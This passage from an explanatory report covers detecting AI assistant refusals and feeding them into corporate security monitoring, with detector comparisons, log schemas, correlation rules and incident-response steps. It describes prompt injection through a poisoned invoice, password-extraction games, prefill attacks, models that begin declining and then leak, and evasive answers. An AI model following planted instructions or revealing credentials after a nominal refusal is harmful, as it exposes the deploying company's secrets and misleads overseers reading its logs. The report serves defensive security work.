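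Judges can also fail to give a verdict. OpenAI's o1 refused to classify refusals so often that von Recum and colleagues couldn't evaluate it as a judge. The evaluation software in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) counts any detector output without the expected wording as "not a refusal" and doesn't log the failure separately. This may shift a percentage slightly in an experiment, but in a SOC a broken detector would produce a log that looks the same as one from a day without refusals. The software should fail closed by recording the reply as unchecked.

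### Trained detectors

To build a trained detector, developers collect replies, label each one as a refusal or not, and train a fairly small model to predict the label. The detector scores each new reply, and a threshold determines whether that score counts as a refusal. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, did this early on with ChatGPT's replies to 1,706 prompts and reached 96% accuracy. They also noted that refusals lie on a continuum, so they had to force several kinds of reply into two classes.

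Several later detectors are free to download, and their training data say a lot about what they will flag:

- garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses, has a detector trained on about 19,900 synthetic samples.
- Nous Research's *Minos v1* reads the question and the reply together. Nous Research trained it on 387,134 examples and uses it to keep refusals out of synthetic training data. Its overview says that Minos "excels" at the task but gives no accuracy figure.
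- The detector that natong19, in *Refusal Classifier*, describes builds on a model covering more than 1,800 languages. Its 112,102 training samples are half refusals and half not. It is also meant to catch moralising, disclaimers and unsolicited advice, which is useful for making a chatbot less tiresome. A SOC would find itself reviewing helpful answers that ended with a safety warning.

The security company Protect AI makes a detector that flags refusals in a model's replies. According to a third-party listing, PromptLayer's *distilroberta base rejection v1*, 92.79% of the replies the detector flags are refusals, and it finds 98.10% of all refusals. *Measuring What Matters* warns that such detectors learn from generic data and may not recognise how a particular application declines requests, and suggests that deployers may need to train their own.

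Researchers' comparisons give a better idea of accuracy. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard matched the human consensus on 96.3% of replies to XSTest prompts, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Both figures probably overstate accuracy, because the comparison left out replies on which the three annotators disagreed. On the 200 replies in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a language model fine-tuned as a refusal judge missed only seven of the 94 refusals, but it wrongly flagged 13 other replies, compared with four for the phrase list.

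*GuardReasoner* (2025) compares many detectors by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses refusals or flags other replies as refusals. The largest GuardReasoner model scored about 90, roughly level with GPT-4. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, scored 56, and OpenAI's moderation service scored 49. A company's existing filter may therefore be good at recognising harmful content but poor at recognising refusals.

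The best of these scores look high enough for monitoring, but most of the test sets contain far more refusals than an office log would. When refusals are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber the refusals it finds. *CompOrca* (2026) labelled 4.23 million replies in a public training dataset, of which only 1.28% failed to comply with the request, and ran published detectors over them. One detector, WildGuard, found nearly all of the refusals but flagged seven times as many replies as the paper's own method did. By the paper's labels, only 19.5% of the replies WildGuard flagged were refusals.

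If the payroll company's assistant refused at the same rate as in the CompOrca data, and WildGuard performed as it did there, 64 of the assistant's 5,000 daily replies would be refusals. WildGuard would catch about 62 of them and also flag about 256 other replies. Its overall accuracy would still be nearly 95%. A program that labelled every reply as compliant would score 98.7% on the CompOrca data without finding any refusals. A company choosing a detector should therefore ignore overall accuracy and measure what share of the flagged replies in its own traffic are refusals.

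A detector can also learn a shortcut from its training data instead of learning to recognize refusals. The detector in *AfriGuard* (2026) reads both the prompt and the reply, and it covers ten African languages, which English phrase lists can't. But in its training data, every unsafe prompt comes with a refusal and every safe prompt with an answer, so the detector could get every training example right by judging only the prompt. If it learned to do that, it would report a refusal when the model had answered a dangerous request, which is the worst mistake it could make in a security log.

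### Four replies, three methods

Suppose the payroll assistant produces these four replies. The phrase-matching results follow from the rule above. The judge's column gives the verdicts that Saha and colleagues' instructions call for. A trained detector has no written rule, so its column is a prediction based on how such detectors are trained.

| Reply | Phrase matching (Pfister and colleagues) | Judge (Saha and colleagues) | Trained detector (expected) |
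|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Not a refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| "I'm sorry to hear you're locked out. You can reset your own login on the staff portal, but I can't share the database password." | Refusal | Not a refusal | Depends on how its developers labelled partial answers |
| "No puedo ayudarte con eso." (Spanish for "I can't help you with that.") | Not a refusal | Refusal | Refusal if trained on Spanish, otherwise doubtful |
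| "I cannot open that file." | Refusal | Probably a refusal | Probably a refusal |

Phrase matching misses the flat refusal because the list has "i can't assist" and "i can't provide" but not "i can't help". Adding that phrase would catch that reply, and adding Spanish phrases would catch the third reply. A company whose staff use 12 languages would have to maintain 12 lists.

The sympathetic reply is harder to classify. Phrase matching flags it as a refusal because of the opening condolence, which is unrelated to the actual refusal at the end. Under the judge's instructions, the reply doesn't count as a refusal because the assistant tried to help. But the assistant refused to give the database password, the one part of the request that matters to security. Under PL-Guard's four classes, this would be a partial refusal, and an analyst could search for partial refusals that mention credentials.

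### "Will not" and "cannot"

All three methods will probably flag "I cannot open that file", even if the only problem is a damaged spreadsheet. Whether that reply is a refusal depends on the definition, and researchers have chosen opposite ones. The annotators for *Refusal-Gated Decoding* were told that reporting a request as impossible is not a refusal. The rubric in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) counts a clear statement of either unwillingness or inability. Arize's commercial evaluator, *Refusal*, groups safety refusals with replies that information is missing or that a question is out of scope, and its overview doesn't give an accuracy figure. Two companies could therefore use reputable tools on the same log and report very different numbers of refusals.

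Annotators in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also disagreed about some of these replies, including requests for clarification and replies that stated a limitation but then gave some help. WildGuard labelled these examples as refusals.

Another classifier could sort refusals by cause, but published results are discouraging. von Recum and colleagues had four people label 501 refusals using their 16 categories, and all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Their best trained classifier matched the majority label 52.47% of the time and the best language model 52.10%, while guessing would match it less than 8% of the time. The trained classifier was also cheaper, at about half a cent per 1,000 replies.

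These refusals were chosen for variety, which made them harder to classify than a typical sample, and sorting refusals into "will not" and "cannot" should be easier than sorting them into 16 categories. But some of the difficulty would remain, because models often decline in one short sentence without giving a reason. In those cases, the annotators had to guess the reason from the request.

The taxonomy has a category for refusals that follow the developer's system prompt, such as an instruction never to discuss credentials. Von Recum and colleagues left this category out of their classifier's training data because public datasets rarely include system prompts. A company that relies on system prompt rules to protect the payroll database would need to supply its own labelled examples.

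The application's other records may offer an easier way to tell, in many cases, whether the assistant refused or was unable to do the task. If the log shows that the assistant tried to open a file and the file server returned an error, the assistant couldn't open it. If it didn't try, either it had no tool for opening files or the model decided not to use it, and the application's configuration shows which tools were available. A detector that reads only the reply can't check these records.

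### Having the model label its own refusals

This guesswork might be unnecessary if the model marked its refusals as it wrote them. Developers can train it to do this by putting a special marker, called a refusal token, at the start of example refusals. The model then learns to write the token before declining. Developers can use one token for all refusals or a different one for each category. They can also raise or lower a token's probability to make the model refuse more or less often, without further training.

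Refusal tokens were originally meant for that control, but they would also work well in a log because a program can read the token whatever language the reply is in. The provider could also record the token's probability when the model answers, to find requests that the model nearly refused. A deployer that buys access to the model through an API would see neither the token nor its probability unless the provider passed them on.

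A label can also be a field in a structured reply. In one of AfriGuard's examples, the user wants a speech alleging foreign-backed coups. The output has three tagged parts: a safety label ("unsafe"), a category for political manipulation, and a reply that declines and offers a factual overview instead. A deployer could ask for something similar in the system prompt, without training anything:

```json
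{
  "answer": "I can't share that password.",
  "outcome": "declined",
  "reason": "not_permitted",
  "concern": "repeated requests for credentials"
}
```

Adding "not_able" as another possible reason would let this format record the difference between "will not" and "cannot" while the model has the request, the system prompt and its list of tools in context, though the reason would still be only the model's self-report.

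An attack can fail without the model refusing. In one version of the Gandalf game, the chatbot had to summarise whatever the player wrote. If the player told it to reveal the password, a good reply summarised the message as a request for the password. Such a reply contained no apology or refusal. Pfister and colleagues left this version out of some of their analyses because simple phrase checks couldn't reliably identify the blocked attempts.

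The same thing could happen with the poisoned invoice. A well-behaved assistant would summarise the invoice and ignore the hidden instruction to fetch credentials. No refusal detector should flag that reply. The deployer could fill the gap with a reporting tool, a function the model can call while answering normally to record that it found something suspicious and where. The log entry would include the invoice's name, so the security team could remove it before another assistant read it. This is the most useful thing self-labelling could add, because no other method in this section can find these attacks.

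Most evidence on whether models would label their refusals reliably is indirect, and some is worrying. One defence in the game Gandalf was a second call to the same model to check whether the reply gave away the password. In the general version of the game, players still got the password in 61% of sessions against GPT-4 and 44% against GPT-4o mini. Pfister and colleagues think that using one model for both jobs left the reply and the check open to the same attacks. A label the model writes in its reply is even less independent than a separate check.

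A model that is tricked into answering also has no refusal to label, so an accurate label would be "answered" and would not alert the SOC. Saha and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini to refuse medical and legal questions from one user, then gave it the opening words of an answer and asked it to continue. It answered in about 60% of cases when given five words and about 92% when given 100. GPT-4o was much more resistant, answering in 7% and 21% of cases.

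Evasive answers are a problem for the opposite reason, because the model doesn't give the user what they asked for and never says so. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the state's position. The paper uses a judge with twelve refusal categories because phrase matching couldn't find these replies. Training a model to evade in this way wouldn't obviously teach it to label the result as a refusal. An office assistant might evade more mildly, for example by answering a request for the payroll configuration file with a general explanation of configuration files. A judge that reads both the request and the reply has some chance of detecting the evasion.

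A wrong label can also hide a leak. In Li, Liu and colleagues' experiment, every model sometimes began by declining and then answered anyway. The number of such replies, out of 510 per model, ranged from 8 for Claude 3 to 52 for Vicuna-7B. A marker at the start of those replies would have labeled them as refusals. An analyst who saw six refused requests for the payroll password might close the case, even though the fourth reply went on to reveal it.

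A deployer that uses self-labels should therefore also run a separate detector on the text and log both results. If a reply is labeled "declined" but the detector finds an answer in it, someone should read that reply before the others.

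## The case for alerting the deploying organisation's security team

There is a strong case for alerting a company's own security team when its assistant refuses a request, because the meaning of a refusal often depends on who was asking. If the finance account belongs to a payroll administrator working on her usual laptop the day before the pay run, the six requests look like the work of someone who has lost her access. If the account logged in that morning from a new device, in a country where the company has no staff, the same requests look like a break-in. Only the company has the login records, device list and staff directory needed to distinguish the two cases.

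Pearcy (2025), in *Enhancing AI Security with HiddenLayer’s Refusal Detection*, illustrates this argument with a request for a credit card number. Whether the request is malicious depends on what the application is for, whether the user has logged in and whose card it is. A general-purpose filter has none of this information, so Pearcy wants deployers to write their own rules into the model's instructions and then watch for refusals.

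A refusal under the company's own rule is better evidence than a refusal under someone else's, because it shows that a message or document contained a request for something the company had specifically forbidden, such as disclosing credentials. A refusal by Anthropic's "cyber" classifier shows only that the request resembled something on a provider's list.

If refused attackers tend to try again, as Tenable argues, a security team alerted to an early attempt may also be able to stop a later one. Early alerts matter more if prevention is unreliable, and the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns security teams that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

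The password game that Pfister and colleagues studied is some evidence that attackers succeed after refusals, since players could keep rewording their requests and often won. But every player was trying to get the password, so the game can't show how many of the people who get refused in an ordinary office are attackers.

### What HiddenLayer and Tenable are selling

Pearcy calls refusal monitoring an "early and high-accuracy warning system", and Tenable calls a refusal a "high-fidelity" signal. Each company is describing a product it sells, and neither announcement gives the rate of false alarms or the share of attacks that produce no refusal. A buyer should ask for both figures, measured on traffic like its own.

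HiddenLayer's detector is a specialised language model that reads the output of any provider's model and sends real-time alerts to the SOC. Pearcy claims only "basic" coverage of languages other than English. The product can also block users when a model refuses them, which seems risky without further checks. In the poisoned invoice case, this setting would lock out the employee who had only opened the file.

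Tenable's detector is part of a product that, according to Tenable, monitors how employees use ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot. Customers can't add their own logging to those services' code, so an outside monitor is useful. The detector sorts refusals by patterns in the model's reply, regardless of what the user wrote. One type, the "Bold No", is a flat refusal of something extremely dangerous. Another, "Empathy", covers replies to people who express distress, including suicidal thoughts, while asking for something prohibited. Such an employee may need urgent help, but a team hired to catch intruders is probably the wrong one to provide it. A company that buys such a tool should decide in advance who receives those alerts.

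Tenable describes its method more cautiously than its headline suggests. It treats a refusal as a sign that an incident "might be occurring", and correlates refusals with the user's inputs and the actions of AI agents. This is the most defensible form of the case for deployer alerts, because a refusal is one piece of evidence among several and the SOC gets an alert when the combined evidence points to an incident.

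Official advice partly supports this position. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* recommends logging prompts and tool calls, and alerting on unusual patterns such as repeated attempts to override a model's instructions. It doesn't mention refusals, but a refusal is often the easiest way to spot such an attempt.

### Getting a refusal into the SIEM

Before an analyst can see a useful alert, the company has to capture the refusal, convert it to a common format, link it to a person and a device, and compare it with other activity. Early mistakes are hard to fix. If the company didn't record the model's reply, for instance, it can't later determine whether that reply was a refusal.

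The application is the best place to capture the event because its developers can log the user, any attached documents and the refusals that never reach a provider. But every development team has to write the logging code, and a company with thirty AI applications may end up with thirty versions of it.

A gateway captures traffic from many applications, but it misses any request that an application refused by itself. For the gateway's own refusals, Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a design proposal from a group working on the Kubernetes system for running software, calls for recording which guardrail rule decided the outcome and whether it allowed or denied the request. An analyst could then go straight to that rule.

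The remaining option is to use the provider's own logs. Elastic, which sells search and SIEM software, first built a prototype that intercepted traffic to its own AI assistant, then switched to an integration with Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock's logs already included prompts, responses and guardrail results, and Elastic's software could collect them from Amazon's storage or logging services. This takes much less work than changing each application, but the deploying organisation gets only the fields the provider chose to record.

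Next, the company normalises the event by renaming the provider's fields to match a common schema. A developer task for the website software Drupal, Drupal's *[Layer 2] Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions (gen_ai.*)*, is to put OpenAI's `finish_reason` and Anthropic's `stop_reason` into a single field. The values in that field still differ between providers, so the company also has to translate them.

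A refusal log can easily record the wrong identity. In Elastic's example, the user ID is an identity in an Amazon cloud account. If the payroll assistant calls Bedrock under one service identity for the whole staff, every employee's refusals will appear under that identity. A rule that counts refusals per user would then fire constantly without showing which employee was involved. The application has to pass along the employee's own ID, which the SIEM can use to look up the person's role, usual devices and recent logins.

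Then the SIEM correlates the refusals, first with each other and then with other events. Elastic has published a query for refusals that a model writes in ordinary text. It finds replies that contain "I cannot provide any information about" and ended normally, and returns any user who received three or more in a day. The logic is sound, but the query matches only one phrase, so it would miss all six payroll refusals if the assistant wrote "I can't share that password". It also reads `gen_ai.completion`, a field that OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* now lists as deprecated.

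Elastic also ships ready-made rules for refusals by Bedrock's guardrails. One of them, *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*, fires when a user has more than one violation. Elastic says the rule runs every ten minutes, looks back over an hour and raises a medium-severity alert. It counts violations separately for each model, so a person who triggers one violation on each of two models won't set it off.

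Elastic's rule *Unusual High Denied Sensitive Information Policy Blocks Detected* counts blocks under a single policy and fires when a user has more than five. If a guardrail had blocked the six payroll requests under that policy, the sixth would have triggered the alert. But the assistant probably declined them in its own words, without a guardrail block, so the count would be zero.

These rules compare refusals only with other refusals. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* lists new model deployments and tests of compliance policies as possible causes of false alarms. Both can produce a burst of blocks from one account without an attacker. Rules that also considered the account's other activity, such as files it opened or passwords it retrieved, should avoid many of these false alarms.

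### Which schemas can express a refusal

A rule is easier to share and maintain if the schema has a standard place for the refusal and its category. None of the main schemas yet has one that covers refusals in ordinary text.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data that programs report about their own operation. Its fields for generative AI include the stop reason (`gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`), a conversation ID, the model requested and the model that answered. A difference between the last two would reveal a fallback. OpenTelemetry has no field for a refusal category, and its generative AI fields don't identify the user.

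Stop reasons are only loosely standardised. OpenTelemetry's Python code lists "content_filter", "error", "length", "stop" and "tool_calls" but accepts any other text, so Anthropic's "refusal" can pass through unchanged. In Koog, a toolkit for building agents, *FinishReasonType* also has a custom type that keeps a vendor's value unchanged.

If a provider returns a refusal as an error, the provider's error code should go in another field, `error.type`. A model-written refusal appears only in the text of the reply. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording that text optional, because it is likely to contain personal or sensitive information. A company that keeps the default would record the six payroll refusals as six calls that finished normally.

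Deployers could work around this with OpenTelemetry's evaluation fields, which hold the name of a test, a label and an explanation. A refusal detector could write "refusal" as the test name and "partial" as the label. But other companies' tools wouldn't recognise these entries unless they used the same names.

OpenTelemetry still marks these conventions as in development and has moved the definitions to a new repository. In May 2026, eeee2345's *OTEP* proposed five fields for threat detections on AI agents, including the matched rule, its severity and whether the system allowed an action, blocked it, warned about it or asked for approval. eeee2345 closed the proposal the same day, after a maintainer suggested continuing the discussion in the new repository.

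Microsoft has gone further in its own code, documenting a library that can record a guardrail's decision, a machine-readable code, a reason, the policy's name and an ID for matching the event with one in a SIEM. The library can also store a hash of the input, a short fingerprint that lets an investigator match two copies of a prompt without the log containing the text. Microsoft says the Python version also accepts details of the user. These fields are enough to record a classifier refusal and its category. But when a model declines in its own words, there is no guardrail decision for the library to record.

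The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) covers all kinds of security events, from logins to malware. According to VentureBeat's *OCSF explained*, using it means spending less time rewriting field names and more time connecting detections across products. Version 1.8.0, which AWS dates to 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a copy of that part of the schema, shows that the profile adds one object for the model and one for the message context, but has no dedicated field for a refusal or its category.

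OCSF users can still record a refusal in the `unmapped` section. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a standard for logging AI agents called *AOS tracing with OCSF*, which records agent activity as OCSF's "API Activity" and puts the AI details in that section. Its examples name the agent as the user. Anyone who copies them for a staff assistant should change this, because a rule that groups events by user would otherwise combine everyone who had spoken to the same assistant.

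Elastic takes its common AI fields from OpenTelemetry, so its *Gen AI fields*, all still in beta, have the same gaps. The Bedrock rules use additional fields for the policy, the action taken, the confidence level and the type of violation. These can record a refusal and its category, but they aren't among the common fields, so a rule written for them won't automatically work with another provider.

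CrowdStrike, another security company, sells AI Detection and Response (AIDR), which checks AI traffic against a customer's policies. CrowdStrike's *Next-Gen SIEM* lists five possible outcomes: "allowed", "alerted", "blocked", "reported" and "transformed", which means that AIDR redacted or changed some of the content. Each event also includes each detector's results, the user, the source address and an ID for tracing the request. These fields record AIDR's decisions, not the model's, so if AIDR found no policy violation in the payroll requests and the model then declined them, the logged outcome would be "allowed".

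The categories on CrowdStrike's sample dashboard can also mislead. The dashboard labels a block from the language detector as "LLM Prompt Injection" unless a detector further down its list also fired. An employee who wrote in a language the company doesn't permit could therefore appear on the chart as an attacker.

| Schema | Refusal by a filter | Category | Refusal in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
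| OpenTelemetry | Stop reason or error code | No field | Only in the reply's text, which is off by default |
| Microsoft's guardrail record | Yes | Yes, as a code | No |
| OCSF's AI profile | No dedicated field | No field | No dedicated field |
| Elastic, common fields | Stop reason | No field | Only in the reply's text |
| Elastic, Bedrock integration | Yes, for guardrails | Yes | Only in the reply's text |
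| CrowdStrike AIDR | Only AIDR's own blocks | Yes, by detector | No field |

### A sample event and a correlation rule

The payroll company can still build a workable event from these parts. This one follows OWASP's pattern but names the employee's account as the user. It shows the time as a date instead of OCSF's count of milliseconds to make it easier to read.

```json
{
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "class_name": "API Activity",
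  "activity_name": "Model Request",
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:14:07Z",
  "status": "Success",
  "actor": {
    "user": {"uid": "finance-0417"},
    "session": {"uid": "chat-8842"}
  },
  "src_endpoint": {"hostname": "FIN-LAPTOP-22", "ip": "10.0.4.17"},
  "api": {
    "operation": "chat",
    "service": {"name": "staff-assistant"}
  },
  "unmapped": {
    "ai_outcome": {
      "result": "refused",
      "decided_by": "model",
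      "found_by": "refusal_judge",
      "category": "credentials",
      "provider_value": "end_turn",
      "model_requested": "claude-fable-5",
      "model_answered": "claude-fable-5",
      "turn": 6,
      "documents_read": [],
      "transcript": "restricted-store/chat-8842"
    }
  }
}
```

The status is "Success" because the API call worked, so a rule that checks only the standard fields will still miss the refusal. The refusal is recorded in `ai_outcome`, where the result can be "refused", "partial", "answered" or "unchecked". "Unchecked" means the detector failed to classify the reply. The category comes from the company's own detector because the provider didn't supply one.

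The event contains a pointer to the conversation instead of its text, because otherwise everyone who can search the SIEM could read what employees had typed to the assistant. CrowdStrike similarly offers a second view of its events that leaves out prompts, replies and source addresses but keeps the detectors' results.

The rule looks for repeated refusals in one category by one account, followed by an unusual access:

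```text
A = refused or partly refused requests
    from one user, in one category
    with at least 3 different turns within 30 minutes

B = access to a file or credential
    by the same user, or by an assistant acting for that user
    within 24 hours after the third refusal in A
    where the user has not opened the item in 90 days
       or the user's role does not require it

if A and then B:
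    raise a high-severity alert with both sets of events
if A alone:
    add a note to the user's risk record, without an alert
```

In the payroll case, the third refusal satisfies the first half of the rule at about 9:07. Suppose that at 11:40 the same account opens a backup folder for the first time, and it contains an old copy of the database's configuration file. The SIEM raises an alert that shows the refusals and the file together. If the real employee had been locked out and reset her password on the staff portal, there would have been no unusual access and no alert.

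These thresholds are only starting points. A company should run the rule on past logs and adjust the thresholds until its analysts can keep up with the alerts. How often the alerts are right is a separate, difficult question.

Counting turns instead of refusals stops an agent's subagents from inflating the count. It doesn't help if the application leaves a refused message in the conversation, a problem the developers have to fix themselves.

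The rule also misses an attack that succeeds entirely inside the chat. If the assistant has already read material containing the password and reveals it on the seventh attempt, the attacker doesn't need to open a file. Scanning the assistant's replies for passwords and keys would cover this route, and the rule could accept a match as its second condition. CrowdStrike's detectors include one for secrets and keys.

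Poisoned documents need a separate alert rule. If six employees open the same poisoned invoice, each may have only one refusal, so a count by user would not reach the threshold of three. Grouping refusals by `documents_read` would reveal the shared invoice. This is a good reason to record that field with every event, even though it will usually be empty.

### Responding to the alert

Official guidance on AI incidents is still developing. NIST's general guide to incident response covers any cybersecurity incident, and *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discusses how it might change. NIST's *AI incident response sketching problem space* gives a working definition of an incident as something that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of information on connected systems, with prompt injection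 as an example.

The most practical material comes from industry. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks, which are written procedures that a SOC can follow or partly automate. The coalition says each playbook covers detection methods, triage criteria, and steps for containment and recovery. The listed topics include prompt injection through several channels, poisoned training data and the abuse of cloud credentials, but not refusals, so a team whose investigation starts with a refusal has to write its own procedure.

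The analyst should first preserve the session by saving the prompts, the replies, the system prompt, any documents the assistant read, a record of its tool calls and the names of the models that ran. If an invoice looks suspicious, the analyst needs a copy before anyone deletes it. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that ordinary response plans rely on evidence being in familiar places, such as system logs and disk images. A conversation with an assistant may not be in the logs or the disk images.

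Much of this depends on decisions the company made before the alert. An abstract for a May 2026 talk, published by NIST (2026), lists prompt logs among the records that responders should arrange in advance to collect. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, adds instructions for keeping a chain of custody and reproducing an incident. Reproducing an incident helps test an explanation but can't replace the original record, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

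The analyst then has to decide whether the hostile request came from the user or from content the assistant read. The best clue is where the refused request first appeared. If the words are in the employee's message, the employee or someone else using the account probably wrote them. If they appear only in an invoice that the assistant opened, the sender of the invoice is the more likely suspect. But people paste text from emails without reading all of it, so a hostile sentence in the user's message doesn't prove that the user was hostile.

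Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User*, which covers a related alert, advises analysts to identify the account, ask whether its owner should be doing this kind of thing, and check for other alerts. In the payroll case, the analyst would check the employee's role, the laptop and the morning's logins. A phone call to the employee may be the fastest way to find out what happened. The analyst shouldn't ask through company chat, because an intruder who controls the account could answer. If the explanation is innocent, the analyst can close the security case.

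How the analyst contains the incident depends on its cause. If an account was stolen, the analyst ends its active sessions, cancels its access tokens and resets its password. If the account's owner is a malicious employee, the company will also want to involve managers and lawyers before the employee learns of the investigation. If the cause was a poisoned invoice, the analyst removes the file from everything the assistant can search, looks for other copies and blocks the sender, and the employee who opened it can keep working.

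In-Q-Tel notes that it can take weeks to understand what went wrong in an AI system, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. For the payroll assistant, the plan might be to disconnect it from files and credentials while leaving it able to answer general questions. In-Q-Tel also wants guidance on when to watch an attacker and when to step in. Watching might reveal what the attacker is after, but stepping in early seems wiser when a payroll password is at stake.

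The last task is to look for a request that succeeded. This search gives deployer alerts their practical value, since a refused attempt matters most if another one worked. The analyst searches forward from the first refusal for reworded requests, partial answers and replies from a fallback model. The analyst should also check activity before the first refusal, because the person may have begun with easier questions, such as where the configuration file is kept. The search should include the company's other assistants and, if a document caused the refused request, every account that opened it.

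The evidence may also lie outside the AI system. A login to the payroll database from an unfamiliar machine would matter more than anything in the chat. If there is any sign that the password leaked, the company should change it at once. Changing it may be sensible even without such a sign, because that is usually easier than proving that nobody has the old one.

If the hidden instruction came from a document, other companies may have received it too. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and urged its partners to build the process into their incident response. With the sender's address, a copy of the instruction and a note of which assistants declined it, another company would know what to search for in its own logs.

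## The case for keeping the detail with the AI provider

Alerting the deployer does not help if the deployer is the attacker. A criminal who builds a tool on a commercial model is a paying customer whose account may look to the provider much like the payroll company's. If the provider explained each refusal in detail, it would be giving that explanation to the person it was trying to stop.

Honest deployers can also pass the detail to attackers. Anthropic intends its `explanation` field for display, so anything precise in it would reach whoever typed the request, including an intruder using a stolen account. If the text identified the phrase that triggered the classifier, the intruder could change that phrase and keep the rest. Withholding the detail would also keep it from employees with legitimate requests, who would find it useful.

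The provider can also compare activity across deployers, which no single deployer can do. Someone who spreads 20 suspicious requests over accounts at 20 companies may cause only one refusal at each, so an alert that requires three refusals from one user would never fire. The provider receives all 20 requests, although it still has to work out that they are related.

### A malware group with several accounts

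Providers publish threat reports about the accounts they ban. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users who appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups and were developing malware. They used ChatGPT directly, so there was no deployer to alert. When they asked outright for malicious code, the model refused. They mostly asked for components that were harmless enough on their own, and probably assembled the malware themselves. They used several accounts and kept returning to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of ongoing development.

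OpenAI closed the accounts and shared identifying details with industry partners. It found no evidence that its models had given the group anything that wasn't publicly available, though it couldn't verify what the group did elsewhere.

This is good evidence that the customer can be the attacker and that the pattern may be visible only across accounts. It is weaker evidence for the value of refusals. The model refused the crudest requests, but most of the work was done through requests it answered, so a log of refusals alone would have missed most of the activity. *Cyber Operation* also doesn't explain what first drew OpenAI's attention, which may have had nothing to do with refusals. And threat reports can cover only the groups that a provider catches.

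### How suspicion builds up at OpenAI

OpenAI usually waits for repeated signs of misuse before it withdraws access. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The warning gives an honest deployer time to find the user responsible, but it also tells a dishonest deployer, usually a week ahead, that it may lose access.

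A milder step is to delay a streamed answer while OpenAI runs extra checks. The text starts to appear only if the answer passes. OpenAI suggests that developers add a loading spinner, so the check may look like a slow server to the user.

In June 2026, OpenAI told users that a high volume of risky cybersecurity or biology requests could temporarily trigger extra checks on everything they sent. It also planned to let activity in its coding tool, Codex, affect checks in ChatGPT. Some versions of its products still showed users a message that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", but the newer message was only "This content can't be shown". From the older message, someone probing the safeguards could learn which subject had raised suspicion and that the flags were adding up. OpenAI didn't explain the change, and it may have just wanted a less alarming message.

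By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned checks on every request. It advised people with a permitted request to try again with a narrower scope and less technical detail. The advice is sensible, but an honest security engineer who follows it will produce a series of reworded requests on a sensitive subject and could look like a persistent attacker in a deployer's logs.

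None of this would help much with the six payroll requests. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-5 currently concern biological and chemical activity, and both its separate cybersecurity checks and Anthropic's classifier may let the payroll requests through. Keeping the detail with the provider works best against dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as malware, but it works badly for protecting a company's own secrets.

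### How a safety identifier connects the two views

A safety identifier is a label that the deployer attaches to each request so the provider can tell end users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends using a hash of the username or email address. The payroll company might turn `finance-0417` into `u_71c2e0` and send that string with every request from the account. OpenAI can then see that a series of suspicious requests came from one user, but not who that user is. If OpenAI sends a notice about `u_71c2e0`, the company can find the employee by looking up the string in its own records.

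Hashing an email address doesn't fully protect it, because anyone with a staff list can hash every address and look for a match. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, allows a random ID instead, which avoids this problem. Vercel's AI gateway forwards the identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, depending on which one serves the request. If the request falls back to another provider, that provider receives the same identifier.

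OpenAI doesn't require safety identifiers, but if a deployer leaves them out, suspicious cybersecurity activity can get its whole organisation suspended. If the deployer sends them, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. At the payroll company, this could mean that one account loses the assistant rather than the entire finance department.

A dishonest deployer could invent a new identifier for every request so that no single identifier attracts attention. OpenAI partly addresses this because it can still cut off the whole organisation's access after repeated violations.

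A stolen account is harder to handle because the intruder and the employee share an identifier. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation on GPT-5, it blocks the identifier completely. It says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so the employee could remain locked out after the company removes the intruder. The company could give her a new identifier, but a banned user could return the same way, and OpenAI asks deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

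OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* offers deployers "more actionable feedback" about violations if they send identifiers. Some of this feedback now exists, including a dashboard, which OpenAI added in June 2026, that shows blocked requests by identifier. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* also lists two webhooks, which are messages that OpenAI's servers send automatically to an address the customer has set up. One is for a warning to a user and the other is for a deactivation.

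Each notice contains the ID of a "safety case", which the deployer can look up. According to OpenAI's documentation, the case record contains the user's identifier, the time, whether OpenAI issued a warning or a deactivation, and a reason that may be empty. It has no field for a request ID, so the payroll company would learn which employee's account was affected but would have to search that account's history to guess why.

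### Safety alerts about agents

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a security alarm is a different product, the safety alert. Safety alerts cover an agent's actions, not a user's requests, so a refusal alone wouldn't trigger one. If the payroll assistant declined to open the configuration file, there would be no unintended access to report.

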